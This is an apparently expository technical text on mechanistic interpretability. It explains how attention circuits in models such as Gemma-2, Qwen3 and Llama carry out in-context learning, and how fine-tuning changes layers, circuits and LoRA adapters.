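Information has to travel from the demonstrations to the answer position, and researchers can trace that route directly. For example, a prompt might have ten lines that each contain a country, a tab and the country's capital, such as "France" and "Paris", followed by an eleventh line with only "Canada" and a tab. The model has to answer "Ottawa". The demonstrations show that the user wants the capital, but "Ottawa" appears nowhere in the prompt, so the model has to supply it from its weights.

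Because heads can read only earlier positions, "Paris" is the first place where the model can combine the two words and identify how they are related. In *Label Words are Anchors* (2023), Lean Wang, Lei Li and colleagues proposed that information about each example collects at its label (here, the capital), and that attention heads at the answer position then gather it from the labels. In *Revisiting In-context Learning Inference Circuit in Large Language Models* (2025), Cho, Kato and colleagues described a similar route for text classification, in which heads attend most to the labels of demonstrations that resemble the query. Performance fell when they disabled connections along this route, which shows that the model uses it but not that it is enough to do the task.

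### Two steps in Gemma-2 2B

In *Contextualize-then-Aggregate*, Bakalova, Veitsman and colleagues (2025) tested whether it is enough. They used Gemma-2 2B, an open Google model with 26 layers, and five simple tasks that the model does well. To cut the connection from "Paris" to the final tab, they replaced the keys and values that the final tab receives from "Paris", in every head of every layer. The replacements came from a corrupted prompt with the same tabs and line breaks but random words in place of the countries and capitals. All other positions still received the original keys and values from "Paris". By cutting every connection outside a proposed circuit, they could measure how well the circuit does the task by itself.

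The simplest circuit, called parallel, follows the earlier proposals. Each capital receives information from its own country, and the final tab receives information from the capitals and from "Canada", but no demonstration can influence another. With ten demonstrations, this circuit got 41% of the country-capital queries right, compared with 88% for the full model. Restoring the connections from each country to the next country, and from each capital to the next capital, raised accuracy to 80%.

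| Task, with ten demonstrations | Full model | Parallel circuit | Circuit chosen for the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 88% | 41% | 80% |
| Capitalise a word | 99% | 55% | 97% |
| Present to past tense | 99% | 93% | 94% |
| Person to sport | 91% | 80% | 87% |
| Copy a word | 100% | 96% | 96% (parallel) |

Each figure comes from 100 queries, so differences of a few points mean little. But on two of the tasks, the parallel circuit was only about half as accurate as the model.

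Bakalova and colleagues then estimated which heads carry each connection. The connections between demonstrations were mostly in the lower half of the model, and those to the final tab were mostly in the middle and upper layers. They describe a process in which the lower layers first contextualise each demonstration, by adding information from earlier demonstrations to its representation, and the higher layers then aggregate the results at the answer position.

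Another experiment tested what each connection carries by replacing its keys and values with ones from a prompt that differed in a particular way. When the replacements for the capitals came from other correct pairs, such as Japan and Tokyo, the model still produced the right answers at the final tab. When they came from mismatched pairs, such as France and London, the model failed, even though the words were still countries and capitals. These connections therefore carry the relation between the words rather than the words themselves. On the person-to-sport task, however, the model kept over 90% of its accuracy with mismatched pairs, so it apparently identifies that task from the types of words alone. This may help explain why scrambling the labels in a prompt sometimes does little harm.

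The connections from country to country seem to carry information to later positions about what kind of input the task has, and those between capitals seem to do the same for its output. Replacing the countries with other countries didn't lower accuracy, but using replacements that weren't countries did. Many of the resulting errors were copies, such as answering "Canada" with "Canada".

Connecting each capital to all the later countries gave 82%, compared with 80% for the circuit that links countries to countries and capitals to capitals, so the model has more than one route for the same information. Larger models also depended less on contextualisation for this task. The parallel circuit scored 78% in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, compared with 90% for the full model, and 80% in the 27-billion-parameter version, compared with 89%. But on capitalising words it scored only 16% and 34%,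 while both full models scored 100%.

Exchange between demonstrations matters more when some of them are ambiguous. The verb "put" has the same present and past form, so a line with "put" on both sides fits the past-tense task and plain copying equally well. With seven such lines out of ten, the full model still scored 95%, but the parallel circuit fell from 93% on the ordinary task to 56%, mostly because it copied. Bakalova and colleagues also tested a larger circuit, which scored 90%. When they replaced what the final tab receives from the ambiguous lines with activations from an entirely ambiguous prompt, accuracy didn't change. When they replaced what it receives from the clear lines with activations from an entirely clear prompt, accuracy fell to 46%. The clear lines carry the task to the answer, but they can override the ambiguous lines only if those lines have already altered the clear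 ones' representations.

The regression experiments of von Oswald and colleagues include a similar step, since GD++ transforms the inputs before using them. Bakalova and colleagues trained small transformers, with some connections missing, on regression. Shallow models with only the parallel connections did much worse than unrestricted ones, and adding connections between the examples' outputs closed most or all of the gap.

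### Extracting the task as a vector

By the middle layers, the answer position holds a vector that depends on all the demonstrations, and researchers can move that vector into another prompt. In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) ran a model on demonstrations followed by a dummy query, such as "Peru". They took the residual stream vector at the answer position in one layer and patched it into a run on the real query alone, such as "Canada". If the model then answers "Ottawa", the vector must have carried the country-to-capital relation, because it came from a prompt that didn't mention Canada.

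Li, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models*, repeated the procedure on Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. For each task, they tried several layers and kept the one that gave the highest accuracy on 50 queries. It was usually near the middle of the model, probably because the layer has to be high enough for the demonstrations' information to have arrived, but low enough to leave layers for further processing. Overwriting the vector also erases any information about "Canada" at the answer position, so the layers above have to retrieve the country again and find its capital.

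Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) took a different approach in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, building the vector from individual attention heads. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, describe how to select the heads. The researcher first averages the output of each head a over many correct prompts for a task, which gives a vector ā. The researcher then shuffles the labels in a prompt, so that the demonstrations no longer show the relation, and inserts ā in place of the head's output. The head's score is the resulting change in the probability of the correct answer y:

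S(a) = f(p̃ | a := ā)[y] − f(p̃)[y]

Here p̃ is the shuffled prompt and f(p̃)[y] is the probability the model gives to y. If the shuffled prompt gives "Ottawa" a probability of 0.10, and inserting one head's average output raises it to 0.16, the head scores 0.06 on that prompt. Yin and Steinhardt averaged the scores over many prompts and tasks.

The function vector for a task is the sum of the average outputs of the highest-scoring heads, v = Σ ā. Researchers add it to the residual stream without overwriting anything, so the information about the query remains.

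Yin and Steinhardt summed the outputs of the top 2% of heads and added the resulting vector a third of the way up the model as it processed prompts with shuffled labels. In most of their 12 models, this restored most of the accuracy that correct demonstrations give, but not in Pythia 2.8B.

These heads fit the two-step account. Bakalova and colleagues picked the ten highest-scoring heads for each of their tasks, and most of these heads lay on the connections from the capitals (or other labels) to the final tab. A function vector is therefore roughly the output of the aggregation step.

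Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, broke that product down by demonstration. They restricted the final position's attention to the query and one demonstration, recorded the function vector vᵢ that resulted, and repeated this for each demonstration. They then modelled the full vector as a weighted sum:

v ≈ Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

All prompts in a batch shared the same weights. In Gemma-2 2B, the sum had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.925 with the true vector, and adding it to zero-shot prompts reproduced most of the true vector's effect. The demonstrations may still interact, because the restriction applied only to the final position, so in the intact model each vᵢ could still contain information from earlier lines. When Wang and colleagues blocked all exchange between demonstrations, a weighted sum still fitted well, but the weights could be quite different.

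On ordinary tasks, the function-vector heads mainly favoured recent demonstrations, and the exchange of information between demonstrations spread the heads' attention more evenly as prompts grew longer. On prompts with two ambiguous examples for every clear one, the heads attended more to the clear examples, even without this exchange, and the exchange strengthened the preference. To find out how the exchange improves the function vector, Wang and colleagues separately restored its effects on the queries and keys, which determine where heads attend, and on the values, which determine what they copy. Restoring the effects on the queries and keys improved the vector more consistently.

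### Induction heads and function-vector heads

An older explanation, proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), is that induction heads are the main mechanism of in-context learning. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came next, so after "A B … A" it predicts "B". This would help with repeated text, but the country-capital prompt contains no earlier "Canada". A head that matched the final tab with earlier tabs would copy the wrong capital from the prompt, such as "Paris".

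Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find induction heads, they gave each model a sequence of 50 random tokens, repeated once. A head scored highly if, at each token in the second copy, it attended to the token that had followed that token in the first. Most of the top 2% of induction heads were in the early-middle layers, and the top function-vector heads were slightly deeper on average. The two groups had no heads in common in seven of the models and overlapped by 5% to 15% in the rest. Yet function-vector heads in most models scored higher on induction than 90% to 95% of all heads, so heads of one kind tend to show some of the other kind's behavior.

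Yin and Steinhardt then disabled heads by replacing their outputs with an average, and measured accuracy on 19 tasks with ten demonstrations each. Disabling function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than disabling induction heads, especially in larger models. Disabling induction heads reduced accuracy more than disabling random heads, but most of this difference came from heads that scored highly on both measures. When the top function-vector heads were left intact, disabling induction heads in models with more than a billion parameters had about as little effect as disabling random heads. Disabling function-vector heads while leaving the top induction heads intact still reduced accuracy substantially.

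Part of this result may come from how Yin and Steinhardt selected the heads. They scored function-vector heads by how much they improved answers on tasks like the ones in the test, but scored induction heads by their attention patterns on random tokens. Using separate tasks for scoring and testing rules out a fit to particular tasks but doesn't remove this difference between the two scores.

They also explain why Olsson and colleagues, who measured how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, reached a different conclusion. In all but the smallest models, induction heads affected this measure more than function-vector heads did. The measure reflects how well a model uses a long context in general, and it turns out to be a poor indicator of accuracy with demonstrations.

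Induction heads may still matter during pretraining. In the Pythia models, whose training checkpoints are public, they appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and accuracy with demonstrations began to rise at about the same time. Function-vector heads appeared at around step 16,000. Many of them had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps models develop the more effective function-vector mechanism, but they haven't tested this by suppressing induction heads during training.

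### Where a single vector falls short

Li and colleagues found that information about the task is present through most of the prompt, but the form that can produce an answer appears just before the answer is due. Their prompts put "Q:" before each input and "A:" before each answer, so the colon after the last "A" was the answer position. On 12 of 14 simple tasks, task vectors from that colon worked better when the prompt had more demonstrations. Vectors from other formatting tokens, including the "Q", the "A" and the line breaks, had almost no effect on most tasks, even though linear probes could identify the task from nearly all of these tokens.

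Li and colleagues usually put each vector back at the same kind of token it came from. A vector from "Q" could therefore fail even if it contains task information, because later layers may not use that information at that position. When they inserted vectors from some other tokens at the answer position, a few partly restored the task, so the contrast between tokens isn't absolute.

Even at the answer position, one vector sometimes isn't enough. The exceptions among the 14 tasks were counting the colours and counting the fruits in a list of three words. The models improved at these tasks with more demonstrations, but vectors from prompts with 32 demonstrations recovered less than half of the models' accuracy. When a prompt asked for different operations on successive words, the vector produced the first answer but generally not the later ones. The models represented the later operations at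 the commas between answers, but inserting vectors at the commas alone didn't fully restore those operations.

Cheng and Zhang (2026) reported a broader negative result in *Single-Position Intervention Fails*. They moved activations between prompts for different tasks in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (28 layers). For example, they took activations from prompts that convert words to upper case, inserted them into prompts that repeat a word twice, and counted how often the model switched to upper case. Replacing the activation at the last token of the demonstrations never caused a switch at any layer, even though a probe could identify the task there with 100% accuracy from layer 4 on. Replacing the activation at the first token of the query also failed.

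The intervention worked only when it replaced many positions together. At layer 8, replacing all the demonstration tokens made the model switch in 96% of 50 trials. The switch rate was 94% when only the demonstrations' outputs were replaced and 0% when only their inputs were. In a test averaged over three pairs of tasks, replacing 10 of the roughly 19 output tokens produced a switch rate of 10%, while replacing all of them produced 90%. By layer 16, the intervention hardly worked.

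These results are compatible with the task-vector experiments, because the single positions that Cheng and Zhang tested didn't include the answer position. Their findings also fit the two-step account well. At layer 8, the task information is still spread over the labels, so if one label is changed, the others outweigh it. In higher layers, the answer position has already gathered the information, so it is too late for changes to the labels to affect the answer.

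The 96% is also far from typical. The success rates that Cheng and Zhang list for all 56 combinations of tasks average 12% (their text gives 16.7%), and only seven combinations reached 50%. In one of the seven, they moved the upper-case task into prompts that double a number. The upper-case form of "5" is still "5", so a model that stopped doubling and just copied the query would count as a success.

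Cheng and Zhang conclude that the labels store a template for the output's format rather than an abstract task. Format clearly affects their results, since switches between tasks with different output lengths mostly failed. But in Gemma-2 2B, pairs such as France and London have the right format and still ruin the answers, so the labels must carry more than format.

### A lookup among the labels

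In the country-capital task, the model learned the answer in training. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (Gao and Gao, 2026) studies a task in which only the prompt provides the answer. Each line of the prompt contains a short sentence and an arbitrary label, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for compliments, and the model has to label a new sentence. The paper examines three base models, Qwen3-4B, SmolLM3-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, and describes the mechanism as a memory lookup. Each label token stores its own identity and the class of the sentence before it. At the answer position, attention heads find the labels whose stored class matches the new sentence and copy them.

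In Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers numbered from 0, the main groups of heads are:

| Heads | Layers | Function |
|---|---|---|
| About 20 writers | 10–23 | Copy the class of each sentence to its label token |
| 2 query heads | 22–23 | Write the class of the new sentence at the answer position |
| About 90 readers | Mostly 21–29 | Attend from the answer position to matching labels and copy them |
| 24 brakes | 22–34 | Push against the most recent label |
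| Copiers | 30–35 | Help turn what the readers collected into scores for the answer |

To separate the stored label from the stored class, Gao and Gao used pairs of prompts that differ in one respect. They measured each effect on the margin, the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one. When they exchanged "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt, the values at the label tokens in layers 21 to 29 carried 86% of the effect in Qwen. When they kept the labels but replaced one sentence with a sentence of the other class, the keys in the same layers carried about four-fifths of the effect. Replacing a sentence with another of the same class had almost no effect. The readers thus attend to label tokens based on the stored class and copy the label's identity from them.

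The evidence for the readers is stronger than the evidence for individual writers. Disabling 20 readers lowered the margin by 0.74, enough to eliminate a typical margin on those prompts, while disabling 20 random heads from the same layers had no clear effect. No single reader was necessary. Disabling six of the writers had no more effect than disabling six random heads, so the evidence for the writers comes from moving their combined output between prompts. Gao and Gao also kept only 189 of the model's 1,152 heads active at the answer position, and the margin was at least as high as normal. This test confirms how the model reads the memory, but it doesn't show how the model fills it, because all the heads were still active at the label tokens.

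The lookup also depends on a signal that a label has been repeated. Sixteen heads in layers 1 to 9 detect whether any label has appeared twice, and other heads in layers 20 to 23 carry their signal to the answer position. Without it, the readers attend mostly to the first token of the prompt, which holds nothing useful to copy. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60% to 80% with two, and 96% with six. Adding the signal artificially to prompts without repeated labels moved the readers' attention away from the first token.

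The same general mechanism appeared in all three models, with differences in layout. In Llama-3.2-3B, which has 28 layers, the readers are in layers 14 to 27 and the switch is weaker. In both Llama and SmolLM3, many heads together do what two query heads do in Qwen.

Gao and Gao say that this lookup has no step resembling a gradient update. They base this on the circuit they found and didn't separately test it against a gradient-descent account. A single gradient step from zero in the regression setting is also a kind of lookup by similarity, so the two accounts differ less than the claim suggests. But the circuit doesn't compare the model's own prediction for a demonstration with its label, which a second gradient step would need to do. The switch and the brakes also have no obvious counterpart in gradient descent. Lookup therefore describes what these heads do better than gradient descent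 does.

Gao and Gao's readers favour demonstrations that match the query, as Cho and colleagues had proposed, but Bakalova and colleagues found no such preference. When they replaced the keys or the queries on the connections to the final tab with ones from other country-capital prompts, accuracy stayed at about 80%. The tasks may explain the difference, because every country-capital line shows the same relation and so none is more useful for "Canada" than another, whereas labelling a complaint requires the label of the other complaints. The two studies also used different models and methods, which may have contributed.

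### What the route requires

All these mechanisms need the demonstrations to be present when the model answers, because the heads read from the keys and values at the label tokens. A task vector can replace the demonstrations on simple tasks, but it has to be inserted at every use unless its effect can be written into the weights.

The model also needs heads that can read the demonstrations, which it develops during training. Gao and Gao tracked OLMo-2, another open model family, across training checkpoints. The ability to copy a repeated label appeared first, and the ability to choose labels by class appeared last. The 1-billion-parameter version never developed heads that select by class, and it never learned the task.

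Readers don't help if the label tokens lack information about the relevant property. For instance, the models couldn't learn to label words by whether they had an even number of letters, however many demonstrations they were given. When Gao and Gao wrote the missing class information into the label tokens by hand on tasks of this kind, accuracy rose from 50% (chance) to 71%, so the readers could use the information once it was there.

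Even when the lookup works, the model's weights can favor a different answer. Gao and Gao swapped the labels "animal" and "food", so that sentences about animals were labeled "food". The demonstrations and the ordinary meanings of the words then pointed to different answers. In the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion parameters, the two effects almost cancelled out, leaving a margin of −0.03. The margin rose with model size to 1.05 at 8 billion parameters, where the model clearly followed the demonstrations.

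Later training doesn't necessarily disturb this route. The 189 heads from the base version of Qwen3-4B still carried most of the demonstrations' effect in the instruction-tuned version. In another test, 400 steps of LoRA training on prompts with many demonstrations tripled the damage from disabling the reader heads, so fine-tuning can make a model rely on them more. This may not hold for fine-tuning on queries alone, because those prompts contain no labels for these heads to read.

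## Which layers fine-tuning changes, and how

If a fine-tuned model answers from the query alone, what it learned in fine-tuning must be stored in its weights. Finding which layers store it is difficult, because a layer's output can change when its input changes, even if its own weights do not.

Let fₗ be the function that computes what layer l adds to the residual stream before fine-tuning, and gₗ the same function afterwards. If h is the residual stream in the base model and h* the residual stream in the fine-tuned one, the change after layer l is

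h*ₗ − hₗ = (h*ₗ₋₁ − hₗ₋₁) + [fₗ(h*ₗ₋₁) − fₗ(hₗ₋₁)] + [gₗ(h*ₗ₋₁) − fₗ(h*ₗ₋₁)]

The terms are, in order, the change passed up from below, the change in the old layer's output caused by its altered input, and the effect of the layer's new weights. Freezing layer l makes only the last term zero.

In *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning*, Billa (2026) froze the lower half of Pythia-160m, a small open model, and trained the rest. At 40% of the model's depth, inside the frozen part, the activations still changed by 0.071 on a scale from 0 to about 1.41, compared with 0.088 when no layers were frozen. Most of the change at that depth therefore didn't need new weights in the frozen layers. It probably came from the token embeddings, which sit below the first layer.

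### Larger changes near the output

The frozen runs were part of a larger comparison. Billa fine-tuned 15 models, with 110 million to 6.9 billion parameters, in 240 runs and measured how much their activations changed at seven depths. Most of the models were transformers, but one was a recurrent network and another a state-space model, neither of which uses attention.

For each run, Billa passed 290 short texts through the model before and after training, averaged the activations over the tokens of each text, and arranged them in a table with one row per text. After centring both tables and scaling them to the same overall length, Billa rotated one to fit the other as closely as possible and measured the distance that remained:

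Δ = ‖X − YR‖

X and Y are the tables from before and after training, and R is the best rotation. This measure, the Procrustes distance, is 0 if the tables differ only by a rotation and √2 if they are essentially unrelated. The slope of a straight line fitted through each run's seven distances is positive if the change tends to grow towards the output. Billa also measured the change with CKA, and the slope had the same sign with both measures.

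The slope was positive in 189 of 190 runs with ordinary training methods. In 38 of these runs, Billa froze the lower half of the model, and in another 38, the learning rate fell by 5% with each layer further from the output. Both choices make a positive slope more likely. But the slope was also positive in all 38 runs that trained every layer at the same rate, so the pattern doesn't depend on them.

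The slope can be positive even when the last layer didn't change most or the change didn't build up steadily. Billa trained Pythia-160m with SimCSE, a contrastive objective that gives matching sentences similar activations and different sentences dissimilar ones. The distance rose from 0.13 near the bottom to about 1.18 at 40% of the depth, stayed near that level, then fell to 0.57 at the top, but the slope was still 0.418. In GPT-2 medium, almost all the change was at the end. Averaged over training objectives, the last of the seven measurements accounted for 98% of the total change in CKA, compared with 47% in Pythia-160m.

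The slope also tended to be steeper when the new objective differed more from the pretraining objective. Billa estimated this difference before fine-tuning by comparing the gradients the two objectives produced at the last layer. This tendency appeared in eight of nine models.

The decoder-only models in these runs trained on Wikipedia sentences to predict the next token, fill in missing spans, or arrange sentences by similarity. None learned a labelled task such as SST2. For the task closest to classification, Billa trained BERT, an older kind of transformer that reads text in both directions, to judge whether one sentence followed another. In BERT-base, the slope was 1.16 for this task and 0.27 for predicting hidden words. Billa traces the difference to BERT's existing output layer, which predicted "yes" for 88% of the pairs although only half matched, so most examples pushed the model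 towards the same correction. Other classification tasks may not have such a steep slope. A distance computed over all the texts together also can't show whether training has, for instance, moved reviews with the same label closer together.

### Making every layer change equally

The usual explanation for the slope is that upper layers are closer to the loss and so receive larger updates. If this were the whole explanation, the slope should disappear when every layer's weights change by the same amount. Billa tested this on five models by rescaling the updates after each training step, so that for every layer

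‖ΔWₗ‖ / ‖Wₗ‖ = 0.001

where ‖Wₗ‖ is the overall size of the layer's weights and ‖ΔWₗ‖ the size of the update. Suppose two layers both have weights of size 50, and the optimiser proposes an update of size 0.01 for the lower one and 0.2 for the upper one. The control multiplies the lower layer's update by 5 and divides the upper layer's by 4, so both become 0.05. The updates keep their directions.

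The results for next-token prediction, including two larger models that Billa added later, were:

| Model | How attention and MLP connect | Slope, ordinary training | Slope, equal updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-125m | In sequence | 0.208 | 0.296 |
| GPT-2 medium (345M) | In sequence | 0.513 | 0.605 |
| Pythia-160m | In parallel | 0.131 | 0.000 |
| CodeGen-350M | In parallel | 0.272 | 0.160 |
| OPT-1.3B | In sequence | 0.219 | 0.099 |
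| Pythia-1.4B | In parallel | 0.174 | 0.265 |

In GPT-2 medium, the slope became steeper, so larger updates in the upper layers can't have caused it. In Pythia-160m, the slope vanished. Billa first connected this difference to how the layers are built. In GPT-2 and OPT, the MLP reads the residual stream after attention has added to it, whereas in Pythia and CodeGen, attention and the MLP read the same input and the layer adds both outputs at once. But the two larger models don't fit that explanation. Equal updates more than halved the slope in OPT-1.3B and made it steeper in Pythia-1.4B, and Billa concludes that the difference between the designs in the smaller models is not a fixed property.

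With equal updates, Pythia-160m had a slope of zero even though its layers changed by different amounts. Its distances rose from 0.37 near the bottom to 0.96 at 40% of the depth, then fell to 0.48 at the top, and a straight line fitted to that rise and fall is flat. The overall change was also much larger than in ordinary training, where the distance at 40% was 0.09. Billa had chosen the 0.001 ratio to keep the total change comparable, but it didn't do so in this model, so the two runs differ both in how far the model moved and in how the updates were distributed.

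The control can also amplify noise. With SimCSE, the slope fell to about zero or below in all four small decoder-only models. Billa attributes this to the objective giving the lower layers almost no gradient, so that scaling their updates up to the common size mostly magnifies random variation. A slope may therefore disappear because of what the control does to the lower layers, so its disappearance doesn't necessarily show what caused the original slope.

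A slope that survives the control is also hard to interpret. Billa takes it as a sign that the model's own structure concentrates change near the output. That may be right, but equal changes to the weights can produce unequal changes in activations, because each layer's activations also reflect the changes made in the layers below it. This accumulation alone could produce some upward slope, even if no layer had a more specialised role than any other. The control addresses the size of the updates rather than the size of the gradients. AdamW, the optimiser in these runs, already adjusts each weight's step for the recent size of its gradients, so larger gradients don't translate directly into larger steps.

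The experiment shows that unequal updates account for the slope in some small models but not in others. The evidence for larger models is limited. With ordinary training, next-token prediction produced slopes between 0.13 and 0.22 in OPT and Pythia models of all sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters, although Billa used LoRA from 2.7 billion upwards. The equal-update control covered only models up to 1.4 billion parameters, with one run for each of the two larger models in that control.

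The layers whose activations change most are not necessarily the best ones to train. Billa compared LoRA adapters placed in those layers with adapters placed in randomly chosen layers, keeping the number of trainable weights the same. In Mamba, a state-space model, training the layers that changed most gave a lower loss in five of six comparisons, but the results for BERT were mixed. Spreading the adapters over all the layers usually worked better than either choice.

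### The same heads after training

Distances between activations show where a model changed, but not what its new weights do. To find that out, researchers look for the circuit that performs a task in the base model, then check whether the fine-tuned model still uses it.

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2024) studies how fine-tuning affects entity tracking. Each prompt lists seven objects and the boxes they are in ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q…"), then ends with "Box F contains the". The correct next word is "apple". Fine-tuning on arithmetic makes Llama-7B better at this task, even though the training data contains no boxes.

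The circuit in Llama-7B has 72 attention heads in four groups. The first group collects information at the earlier mention of the box's label. The second, at the label in the question, determines the position of the right object in the list. The third passes this position to the last token, where the fourth group, the value fetchers, uses it to attend to the object and copy it.

Prakash and colleagues moved the outputs of the middle two groups between prompts with different objects and labels, which confirmed that these groups carry a position. When the outputs came from a prompt that asked about the third box, the model tended to name the third object listed in the receiving prompt.

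They then replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with its average and measured accuracy, leaving the MLPs intact. They used the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of the model:

| Model | Fine-tuned on | Full model | The 72 heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | Nothing further | 66% | 66% |
| Vicuna-7B | User conversations | 67% | 65% |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% |
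| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, without LoRA | 82% | 72% |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored about zero. The original circuit therefore still works after fine-tuning and accounts for at least 88% of the arithmetic models' accuracy. The base model already had most of that accuracy. Goat-7B gained 16 percentage points over the base model, and the 72 heads alone account for 7 of them. When Prakash and colleagues searched the two arithmetic models for circuits from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including roughly the original 72. The additional heads appeared to do the same jobs as the original ones.

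They used cross-model activation patching to locate the improvement. This method runs two models on the same prompt and copies activations from one into the other. Inserting the outputs of the fine-tuned models' value fetchers into Llama-7B raised its accuracy to the level of the fine-tuned models. Inserting the outputs of the heads that pass on the position also raised accuracy considerably.

The result for the position heads is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than the result for the value fetchers. Value fetchers copy the object itself, so their outputs from a better model will more often contain the right answer. Those outputs also reflect every improvement in the layers below. The inserted position information, however, had to be used by Llama-7B's own value fetchers. They were able to use it because training had left the two models similar enough for one to work with the other's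 outputs.

### What happens during longer training

Arithmetic training improved entity tracking indirectly, whereas Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, trained GPT-2-small directly on a task whose circuit researchers already knew. The model, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, had to complete sentences such as "When Mark and Rebecca went to the garden, Mark gave flowers to" with the name that appears only once.

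In the base model, heads in the lower and middle layers detect that "Mark" is repeated. Other heads then shift the name movers' attention away from "Mark", so the name movers attend to "Rebecca" and copy it to the output. The model also has negative name movers, which lower the correct name's score, and backup heads for the name movers.

Chhabra and colleagues fine-tuned the model on 6,360 examples for between 1 and 100 epochs (passes through the data). They scored it by subtracting the wrong name's logit from the right name's, where logits are the values from which a model computes its probabilities. The average difference rose from about 3.6 before training to 11.6 after 3 epochs and 26.8 after 100. A difference of 3.6 already makes the right name more than 30 times as probable as the wrong one, so most of the increase is in the model's confidence.

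The circuit became stronger in three ways. First, existing heads performed their functions more strongly. For example, the name mover in layer 9 attended less to "Mark" and wrote "Rebecca" more strongly into the residual stream. Second, some backup heads became regular name movers, including one in layer 10 whose direct contribution to the difference rose from 0.4 to 1.8. Third, new heads joined the circuit with the same functions as the existing ones.

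Chhabra and colleagues' measurements suggest that the existing heads mattered far more than the added ones, although they call the added heads one of the main contributors. After 3 epochs, the new circuit scored 11.5, and restricting it to the original heads changed the score by 2.2. After 100 epochs, it scored 26.7, and the same restriction changed the score by only 0.4. In the entity-tracking study, the original heads alone produced less than half the improvement. The two studies used different scores, models and kinds of training, so the share that comes from new heads probably varies.

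More surprisingly, the negative name movers also became stronger, even though they make the right answer less likely. Training evidently doesn't remove every part of a circuit that seems unhelpful. Chhabra and colleagues cite earlier work that links these heads to a model's ability to compensate when other heads fail.

They also used cross-model patching, but moved only the heads' attention patterns. Putting the fine-tuned patterns into the base model improved how well the heads in the original circuit performed, so part of the improvement from fine-tuning comes from better-directed attention. The MLPs above the lowest layer contributed little before or after training, but this is specific to the task. A second circuit they studied, which chooses a year later than a given one, does use MLPs, and fine-tuning strengthened that circuit too.

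The circuit also changed when the training data was wrong. When the target was "Mark" instead of "Rebecca", the average difference fell to −11.1 within 5 epochs. The name movers copied "Mark", and the negative name movers suppressed it. Retraining on the correct data restored a circuit much like the original. Fine-tuning thus seems to adapt available heads when possible, even to produce the opposite answer.

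It is less clear whether fine-tuning always strengthens existing circuits. GPT-2 models that other groups had fine-tuned on general text didn't all show stronger circuits. One trained on Wikipedia scored 3.5, about the same as the base model. Chhabra et al. and Prakash et al. also chose tasks that the base model could already do fairly well, so there was already a circuit to improve. Training for a different purpose, such as turning a base model into an assistant, might bring other heads into use.

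*Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis* (2025) puts more emphasis on change. It tracked circuits through training on several tasks and counted changes in their nodes (components) and edges (the connections between components). On three mathematical tasks, the edges changed at two to three times the rate of the nodes, relative to their initial numbers. So a circuit can keep many of its heads while the connections between them change.

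That ratio may exaggerate the difference. Every edge connects two nodes, so replacing a node also affects its edges. If 10% of a network's nodes change and its edges are spread evenly, about 19% of the edges will touch a changed node. Much of a twofold difference could therefore arise even if the edges between the remaining nodes stayed the same.

### When a weight change acts like a fixed vector

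Fine-tuning can also have a much simpler effect than reorganising a circuit. A LoRA adapter can do nearly the same thing as a task vector, which is a single vector that changes a model's behaviour when added to its residual stream.

Suppose an adapter adds BA to a weight matrix, and x is the input to that matrix. Let b₁ to bᵣ be the columns of B and a₁ to aᵣ the rows of A, where r is the rank. The adapter then adds

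BAx = Σᵢ bᵢ(aᵢ·x)

to the matrix's output. Each bᵢ is a fixed direction, and the number aᵢ·x determines how far the output moves along it. At rank 1, there is only one term:

BAx = b(a·x)

The change in the output then lies along the same line for every input. Its size and direction along that line depend on the input, and the size can be zero.

With a higher rank, the direction can vary. Suppose a rank-2 adapter has b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1). For an input with strengths a₁·x = 2 and a₂·x = 1, the adapter adds (2, 1). Strengths of 4 and 2 give (4, 2), which points the same way but is twice as long. Strengths of 1 and 2 give (1, 2), whose cosine with (2, 1) is 0.8. The direction stays fixed only if the strengths keep the same ratio across all the inputs the model receives, or if the columns of B are nearly parallel.

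For the size to stay fixed as well, the adapter must respond mainly to something that all the inputs share. Write each input as the average input μ plus a remainder e. Then

BAx = BAμ + BAe

and BAμ is the same every time. If BAe is small in comparison, the adapter adds almost the same vector to everything. Researchers call a fixed vector that they add to a model's activations a steering vector.

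Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, put this relationship into one formula. A layer that computes Wx + c, where c is a bias, becomes

(W + m₁ΔW)x + (c + m₂Δc)

after an intervention, with m₁ and m₂ setting the strength. LoRA changes only W, a steering vector changes only c, and ordinary fine-tuning can change both. In two instruction-tuned models with 7 and 9 billion parameters, they trained each kind of intervention at a single layer and varied its strength. The effects followed similar curves. The model's preference for the target behaviour first rose in proportion to the strength and then levelled off, while its ability to produce coherent, relevant text was highest when the intervention was weak. Similar curves don't show that the trained weights had found the same direction as the vector, only that the model responded to stronger interventions in a similar way.

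*Token-Level Off-Policy Learning for Faithful Generation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) emphasises the part that varies, treating each aᵢ as a detector for a pattern in the input and each bᵢ as the response to it. An adapter could then push factual and non-factual text in different directions. This is a hypothesis about the paper's own adapters, which were trained to keep a model's text factual.

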